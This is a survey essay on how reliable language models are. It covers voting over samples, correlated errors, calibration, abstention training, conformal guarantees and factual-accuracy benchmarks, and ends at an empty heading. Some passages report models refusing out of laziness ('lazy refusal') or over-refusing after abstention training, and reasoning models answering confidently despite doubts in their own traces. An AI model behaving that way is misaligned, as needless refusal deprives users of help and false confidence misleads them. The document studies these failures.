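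*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on difficult science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. (The average score can still rise, because voting may gain more on the remaining questions than it loses on these.)

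Althoubi's own experiment tests whether written reasoning makes votes more independent. It compares the same models with and without a written reasoning trace, keeping everything else fixed. With reasoning on, the larger of two models made fewer errors on a set of mathematics problems, but two of its wrong answers to the same problem matched 49% of the time, up from 30%. The chance of a match also rose in the other nine comparisons. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer errors, but voting is less likely to remove the ones that remain.

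*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much less votes are worth when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, N votes are worth N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3. The researchers tried to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this did not improve on ordinary voting.

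Even a small proportion of errors shared by every sample limits how much voting can help. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and in a tenth of those cases every sample makes the same mistake. No number of votes can bring the error rate below 0.1% per step, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is at most 37%. If the errors were fully independent, seven votes per step would raise that chance to 99.97%.

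### Votes from different models

Using several models should help if each has its own weaknesses, and Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves. On factual and exam questions, however, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. The votes of better models may therefore be individually more reliable but less independent of one another.

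In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since counting every model's vote equally also lets weaker models outvote the best one.

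Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different developers can achieve so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 1% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both will miss one false claim in 10,000. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors makes this about 30 times as common.

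Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates were high enough that many shared errors would have occurred by chance. Lower correlation should matter more for very accurate models, which rarely make the same error by chance.

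*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found some mathematics and programming questions that every model got wrong when the models had to write their own answers. No rule for choosing among the models can get these questions right. The problem almost disappeared on multiple-choice tests, probably because at least one of so many models will pick the right option by luck.

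### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

The (1 − e)ⁿ formula underestimates the chance of success if models repair their mistakes, and overestimates it if one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

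Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns do not explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to continue a text in the way it began, which makes further errors more likely when the text already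 contains many.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training these models for correct answers weakens their tendency to imitate, and they noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the text helped ordinary models. Majority voting only slightly improved Gemma 3 12B, the model they tried it on. The million-step system avoids self-conditioning by design, because each call starts without the earlier answers.

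Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that worked through MD5, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short code, in 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. Voting on the individual operations made its arithmetic reliable.

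The models of late 2026 still have trouble with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can program 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of 13-stage tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can make a large difference.

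Real failures don't follow a smooth curve either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes one way a run can derail. An agent leaves a filter out of a data table early on, then treats the table as correct in every later step, so its work is consistent but wrong. Voting on the later steps would not help, because every voter would start from the same bad table.

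### Which errors repetition removes

Repetition works well against random errors, where the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Voting can reduce the rate of these errors below any chosen level above zero with a reasonable amount of computation, especially if it takes place at every step. This limits the error rate but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is correct, and the limit is only as reliable as the evidence that the votes are independent.

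Some errors depend on how the problem is presented to the model, and correcting them requires varying the presentation instead of adding votes. Starting from a different position corrected the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, and a history with fewer errors restored accuracy in the running totals. Rewording the question can also remove "semantic illusions".

Repetition does not remove an error when every attempt lacks the same fact, uses the same wrong method or starts from the same faulty input. A proof checker needs only one correct attempt and can reject a wrong answer that every attempt gives, but a vote measures only agreement. Still, models that lack a fact do not always give the same wrong answer. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek expanded "PGGB" in three different ways, so a vote among them would have had no winner, and the disagreement would have been a good reason to withhold an answer.

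## Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and decline to answer

Disagreement between several runs of a model is a warning that the answer may be wrong. A system with a good enough warning sign could answer only the questions it would get right. It would then be close to sound, even on questions that no proof checker can handle.

### From confidence to a rule for declining

In what engineers call selective prediction, a system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow's rule for when to decline follows the same reasoning as the penalty thresholds for tests. If declining is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, for example, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

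The harm from a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Few people could put a number on the harm of an unnecessary handover or a missed one. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) notes that some researchers stopped using explicit penalties for this reason. They instead rank answers by confidence and plot how the error rate changes as the system answers more questions. The user then chooses a point on that curve.

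Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions. The last two columns in each row show what happens if the system answers every question in that row and the rows above it.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 300 | 295 | 5 | 30% | 1.7% |
| 85–95% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 65–85% | 200 | 150 | 50 | 70% | 10.7% |
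| 35–65% | 150 | 75 | 75 | 85% | 17.6% |
| Below 35% | 150 | 30 | 120 | 100% | 27.0% |

A user who will accept an error rate of 5% can set the threshold at 85% confidence. The system then answers 500 questions and gets 25 wrong. It withholds 245 wrong answers, but also 255 right ones.

The 5% error rate is an average. Answers in the 85–95% confidence band are wrong 10% of the time, and more confident answers bring the average down. A system following Chow's rule decides on each answer separately, so if a mistake is 20 times as bad as declining, it withholds every answer in that band.

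The 5% error rate is also an estimate from a sample. If the true rate were nearly 7%, the system would still make 25 or fewer mistakes in 500 answers about one time in twenty. A user who wants good evidence that the rate is below 5% has to raise the threshold to 95%, which cuts coverage from 50% to 30%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method makes this kind of allowance automatically. They tried it on a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories and gets about 6.5% of them wrong. With 99.9% confidence, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% if the network classified only 79% of the pictures. On pictures they set aside for testing, the error rate was 0.92%. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), they built the option to decline into the network itself, so that it learns to classify and to decline at the same time.

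The results depend heavily on how the system measures confidence. On a harder set of pictures, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures for the same network at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% when they used the network's highest output score, and more than 20% when they used how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

### Why calibration is not enough

The system in the table is well calibrated, since about 90% of its answers in the 85–95% confidence band are right. But 20 of the 200 answers in that band are wrong, and their confidence scores look like those of the 180 correct ones. Calibration is a property of groups of answers and doesn't make any particular answer correct, so someone who acts on one answer from this band still takes a one-in-ten risk.

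A calibrated system's confidence scores can still be useless for deciding when to decline. If a system gets 730 of 1,000 questions right and reports 73% confidence in every answer, it is calibrated, but any confidence threshold accepts either all of its answers or none.

A system that reported exactly half the confidence of the one in the table would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 42.5% would select the same answers as 85% does for the original. Selective prediction only requires that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence value itself, for instance to apply Chow's rule or to decide whether to get a second opinion.

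Researchers measure calibration and ranking separately. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. For ranking, they often use the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

### Where a confidence score can come from

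In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues compared several sources of confidence. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, often with one or both paragraphs removed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Ranking score | Calibration error, other sets | Ranking score, other sets |
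|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Simple classifier reading the model's activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second language model trained to judge answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence after training that scores it | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first four rows concern a model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers. Its stated confidence was no better calibrated than if it had claimed complete certainty in every answer. The model was right 63% of the time, so claiming complete certainty would have given a calibration error of 0.37, the same as the error they measured.

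Token probabilities ranked the answers better but were much too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens in its final answer have probabilities close to 1. Token probabilities can also be too low, because a model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

The simple classifier that read the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, was fairly well calibrated on familiar questions, but its ranking was barely better than chance. Despite its calibration, such a signal hardly helps a system decide which answers to withhold.

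A system can also estimate its confidence from agreement between samples. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, broke GPT-4's answers into claims and counted how many of five new answers repeated each one. This worked better than random scores or a claim's position in the answer, and looked more promising than asking GPT-4 how confident it was. Invented details tend to change from one sample to the next, but checking for agreement, like voting, misses mistakes that every sample shares.

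Agreement among sampled answers is also a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A measure of how much sampled answers differed in meaning had an average ranking score of only about 0.53. Identifying unanswerable questions is a different task from identifying those the model will get wrong, and a signal that works for one may fail at the other.

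### What happens inside a model that declines

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit (a group of connected internal features) in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, by default, leads the model to say it has too little information to answer. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress it, so the model declines to say which sport he plays.

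The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating Claude's "known answer" features. Claude then consistently claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The same failure can happen without any interference, if the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. Claude named a famous paper that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had not written when asked for one of his, but declined to answer when asked about a less famous researcher. The circuit seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the fact requested. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

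Nguyen and colleagues compared a model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know", just before it wrote its first word. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer. The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that something was wrong, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of these questions.

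About 5% of a typical model's components accounted for most of this decision. Components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the first group almost eliminated needless refusals, but when the second group was amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. This seems to be the reverse of Claude's pattern, in which declining is the default. The models and methods differ too much to say which pattern is more common.

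The researchers then trained a small network to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models alone. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, while the models alone declined 32.0%. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions not used in training. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show that the same components can be used to detect a wrong birthday or a faulty calculation.

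### Guarantees for factual claims

Most long answers contain both true and false claims, so withholding the whole answer is wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto's method removes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any confidence score into a guarantee. Suppose the developer has 99 questions for setting the threshold and wants 90% of answers to be free of false claims:

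1. The model answers the 99 questions. Software splits each answer into claims and scores them, and people check which claims are true.
2. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest score at which every claim at or above it is true.
3. The developer sorts the 99 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the 90th.
4. When the model answers a new question, the software deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

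The guarantee follows from how the thresholds rank. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99, in which case every remaining claim is true. With n questions and an accepted failure rate of α, the developer picks the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

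This argument doesn't depend on the model being accurate or the scores being informative. It holds even with random scores, though the method would then have to delete far more of each answer than with informative ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets. It raised the share of short biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, but removed roughly half the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims. One answer about the name "John Estes" listed four people, and the filtered version kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his dates of birth and death.

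Deleting one step of a proof can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by also requiring that the remaining claims include the steps they depend on.

At strict settings, the filter can delete every claim in an answer. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that receive reference documents along with the question. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct, so a system that outputs very little may still score high. They propose also measuring how often an answer keeps at least one claim and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

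The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. A system that achieves 90% overall could achieve 99% on questions about famous people and 60% on questions about obscure ones.

#### When new questions or settings differ

The argument about ranks fails if new questions don't resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee did not hold when the kind of question changed or when the reference material contained distracting text.

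It can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, used a multiple-choice version of the method, which returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. They changed only the temperature and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They ran eight small models with a low temperature and heavy quantization. When they had set the threshold under these same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they had set it under other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

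Lowering the temperature gives the model's most probable option a larger share of the probability. If that option is wrong, the right one is then more likely to fall below the threshold. As a safe remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser describe finding a threshold for each combination of settings and using the most cautious one. This restores the guarantee for those settings, but the system may have to return more options. Companies often change such settings to save money, so anyone offering a guarantee should state which settings it covers.

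### How reasoning training affects abstention

Developers can also train the model itself to decline. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured how well models did this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
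- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The question leaves out a necessary fact.
- The user's meaning is unclear.

One example is the question of how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models recognised 24% fewer of the questions they should have declined. They did worse even in mathematics, where they often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but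 still fail to abstain.

Giving one of the models more time to reason made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and on some questions less likely. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

This is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make models worse at declining. However, the main comparison covers only two reasoning models from early 2025, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Later work suggests that the effect depends on what developers reward. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a different reward made models better at declining.

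### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues rewarded the model for the accuracy of its stated confidence as well as for its answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Claiming 100% confidence earns 0.60 on average, claiming 50% earns 0.55, and claiming 80% earns 0.64. If the true chance is p, the best policy is always to state p, which earns p² on average. The model therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

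Some ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average. A model could score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

This training cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on familiar questions, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training). On other kinds of question, the error was 0.21, which was lower than for any alternative in the comparison but still high enough that a user who relied on the stated percentages would often be badly misled. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

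### Rewarding abstention directly

Another approach is to give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention something in between. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show that this can teach a model to always abstain. If abstaining earns 0.4 points and a model solves fewer than 40% of its problems, it scores higher by always abstaining than by attempting every problem. Once it always abstains, it makes no attempts it could learn from. In a maze task, a program soon learned to always take the safe exit when the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more. When the reward was 0.1, the program almost stopped using the exit.

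Their solution changes what training maximises. If c is the value of abstaining, the new objective is

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model always has a strong incentive to keep attempting problems. The second logarithm discourages errors.

On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of problems a small model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but the model was still far from sound, since at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. It originally solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious version solved at most 17.8%, which is twice the 8.9% it got wrong.

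Although the model had trained only on mathematics, it also became better at abstaining on AbstentionBench. In Minesweeper, rewarding safe play increased the share of games a model won from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution led it to positions easier to finish.

Other researchers have tried to make abstention more useful. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model both for declining and for identifying the missing information, so a good reply to the question about the dog would ask for its weight. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning when the attempt is likely to fail.

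Developers can train models to abstain, but all these experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't show how well the method works on the largest commercial systems.

### What caution costs

*KARL* (2026) says that earlier methods for training models to abstain reduce hallucinations but make models refuse too often and lower their overall accuracy. Models that search the web have an extra incentive to refuse, because refusing takes far less work than a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and counters it by cutting the reward for refusing whenever the model refuses too often.

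People may also prefer confident answers to ones that admit doubt. In a 2024 study, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined human judgments used to train chatbots and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty. Training a model on such judgments may teach it not to express uncertainty. The researchers also found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers sounded certain, so a warning in the text may not be enough to prevent harm.

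A threshold can also become unsafe when people start asking different questions. Suppose the system from the earlier table moves from general knowledge to tax law, and its answers in the 85–95% band are now right only 70% of the time. If each band still contains the same number of answers, the system makes 65 mistakes in 500 answers instead of 25, an error rate of 13%. Its confidence scores look the same, so the company will notice the extra mistakes only if someone checks a fresh sample of answers. This shift in questions is quite likely, because people who find a tool reliable on easy questions tend to give it harder ones.

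### What developers ask their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. Its first version, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This order matches the rewards that Arora and colleagues use, where declining ranks below a right answer and above a wrong one. But the order alone doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is.

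Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated, admitting when it doesn't know something and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also counts needless caveats and vague, overcautious answers as failures, so Claude can't satisfy it by declining more often. Like the Model Spec, it leaves the model to judge how confident it must be to answer.

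## How often the best current models are wrong, and how often they decline

Measured error rates for the models of late 2026 vary widely with the test. One OpenAI model got 49 of 50 research calculations in physics right. Its successor is the most reliable model on a test of easy questions, but it fails about one in thirteen groups of questions when every answer in a group has to be right.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

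*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It measures how dependably models answer easy questions, whereas most benchmarks are designed to find the hardest questions a model can answer. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The prompts without pictures include simple sums, formatting instructions and rules for rearranging symbols.

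The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original question (the seed) and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. A looser measure, family pass@4, requires success only once in four attempts.

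The researchers tested 18 models, without web search or code. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and the rest of the top five were above 96%. All five reached 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, so they can do these tasks, but not every time. Astra had the best family pass^4 score, 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

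The 92.4% is the share of question families that Astra passed, and one mistake among 16 answers is enough to fail a family. Astra failed about one family in thirteen, but only about one in 45 of its individual answers was wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, mistakenly writes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

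Astra's mistakes also cluster. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right in only about 70% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few families that Astra finds difficult. (With only 136 families, chance alone could move a score like this by four or five points either way.)

#### Mostly a problem of seeing

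Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, this included the 31% of all wrong answers that misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture and the 23% that miscounted objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so visual errors made up a larger share of the wrong answers than picture prompts did of the exam.

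Longer reasoning helped models much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This may be because a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully about the wrong scene.

Some visual errors are consistent, so repeating the question would not expose them. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of what people take in from a scene without thinking. One photograph shows a library shelf with gaps between the books, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got it wrong in all three tries. Elorian picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

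#### How the researchers chose the questions

The exam's scores are not error rates for easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, then wrote new seeds and tested each one four times on each of five models from earlier in 2026. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and a failure on it would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam therefore excludes easy questions that all five models always got right, which may be the great majority.

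This filter also selects some questions that models rarely get wrong. If every model had a 1% chance of getting a seed wrong, at least one of the 20 answers would still be wrong about 18% of the time. The exam therefore probably includes both real weak spots and questions that an older model got wrong by chance.

#### Comparison with people

People make mistakes on these questions too. The researchers kept a seed only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and Faisal reports that the raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. If exactly four people tried each seed, about 37% of seeds must have had one wrong answer.

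The human figure should be compared with Astra's 97.8% for single answers, not its 92.4% for whole families. By that measure, the best model made about a quarter as many mistakes as the raters. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only the seeds and the raters may have rushed. Both filters also favour the humans, since one removed questions that models found too easy and the other removed questions that people found too hard.

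The stricter test, which asks the same question four times, is hard to give to people because they remember their first answer. A model starts fresh each time.

### Knowing a lot and declining often

Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for abstaining. The most useful current measurements for questions of fact come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

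The benchmark reports three main numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The third number is the hallucination rate, which people often misunderstand. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

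wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is not the share of all questions, or of all answers, that the model gets wrong.

The two systems described earlier were given the same 1,000 questions. System A got 700 right and 300 wrong, and never declined, so its hallucination rate is 100%. System B got 570 right and 30 wrong, and declined 400, so its rate is 30 ÷ 430, or 7%. If B learned the answers to 200 of the questions it used to decline, it would make no more mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise to 30 ÷ 230, or 13%.

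Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. When Astra lacks the answer, it guesses more often than not, as one would expect of a model whose developers face tests that reward guessing. The rate doesn't mean that most of what Astra states is false, and only Claude Fable 5.2 beats it on accuracy.

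*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model has the lowest hallucination rate among models that answer at least 45% of factual questions correctly. The 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that Carbon did not get right. If Carbon's accuracy were exactly 45%, it would have been wrong on 2.3% of all questions and on about 5% of those it answered. If its accuracy were higher, both figures would be lower.

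The table compares this cautious model with the most knowledgeable one. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are based on an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The figures for Carbon are based on an assumed accuracy of 45%, the minimum. The last row leaves out partly right answers.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
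|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 45% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2.3% |
| Declined or partly right | 9% | 52.7% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4.2% |
| Error rate among answers given | 13% | 5% |

Fable 5.2 gives many more right answers than Carbon, but also about five times as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, Carbon scores higher when L is above about 3.5. A researcher who checks every answer would probably prefer Fable, while a pharmacist who can't check would prefer Carbon. Neither model is sound, and Carbon gets close only by leaving about half of the questions unanswered.

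Some very small models also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% and ranks just behind two of Google's Gemini 4 models. In September 2026, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

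Scores on this benchmark have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly, and the best net score was 4.8. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies that it was wrong on about 24% of the questions. Fable 5.2 has halved that to 12%, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Most of the gain comes from higher accuracy, as the implied hallucination rate fell more slowly, from about 73% to 57%.

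### Conversations and changing answers

Single questions with short answers are a fairly easy test. *HalluHard* (2026) uses 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, where a mistake in an early reply can carry over into later ones. An automated judge follows the citations in each reply and reads the sources in full, so it can also penalize a model for citing a real source that does not support its claim.

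Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in around 30% with search. Search therefore removed up to half of Opus's hallucinations, but far too many remained for anyone to rely on its replies unchecked. The researchers chose difficult tasks, and both developers have since released better models, so rates in late 2026 are probably lower. The 60% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on AA-Omniscience because the two rates have different denominators.

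*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined whether chatbots give the same answer from one day to the next. Staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The chatbots made more mundane errors, such as presenting old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

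Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but asking them every day resembles measuring pass^k with a large k. A chatbot with an independent 99% chance of being right each day would have only about an even chance of being right on all 70 days. When a government changes a benefit or a deadline, however, a chatbot that consistently repeats the old answer becomes wrong.

### When the answer key is wrong

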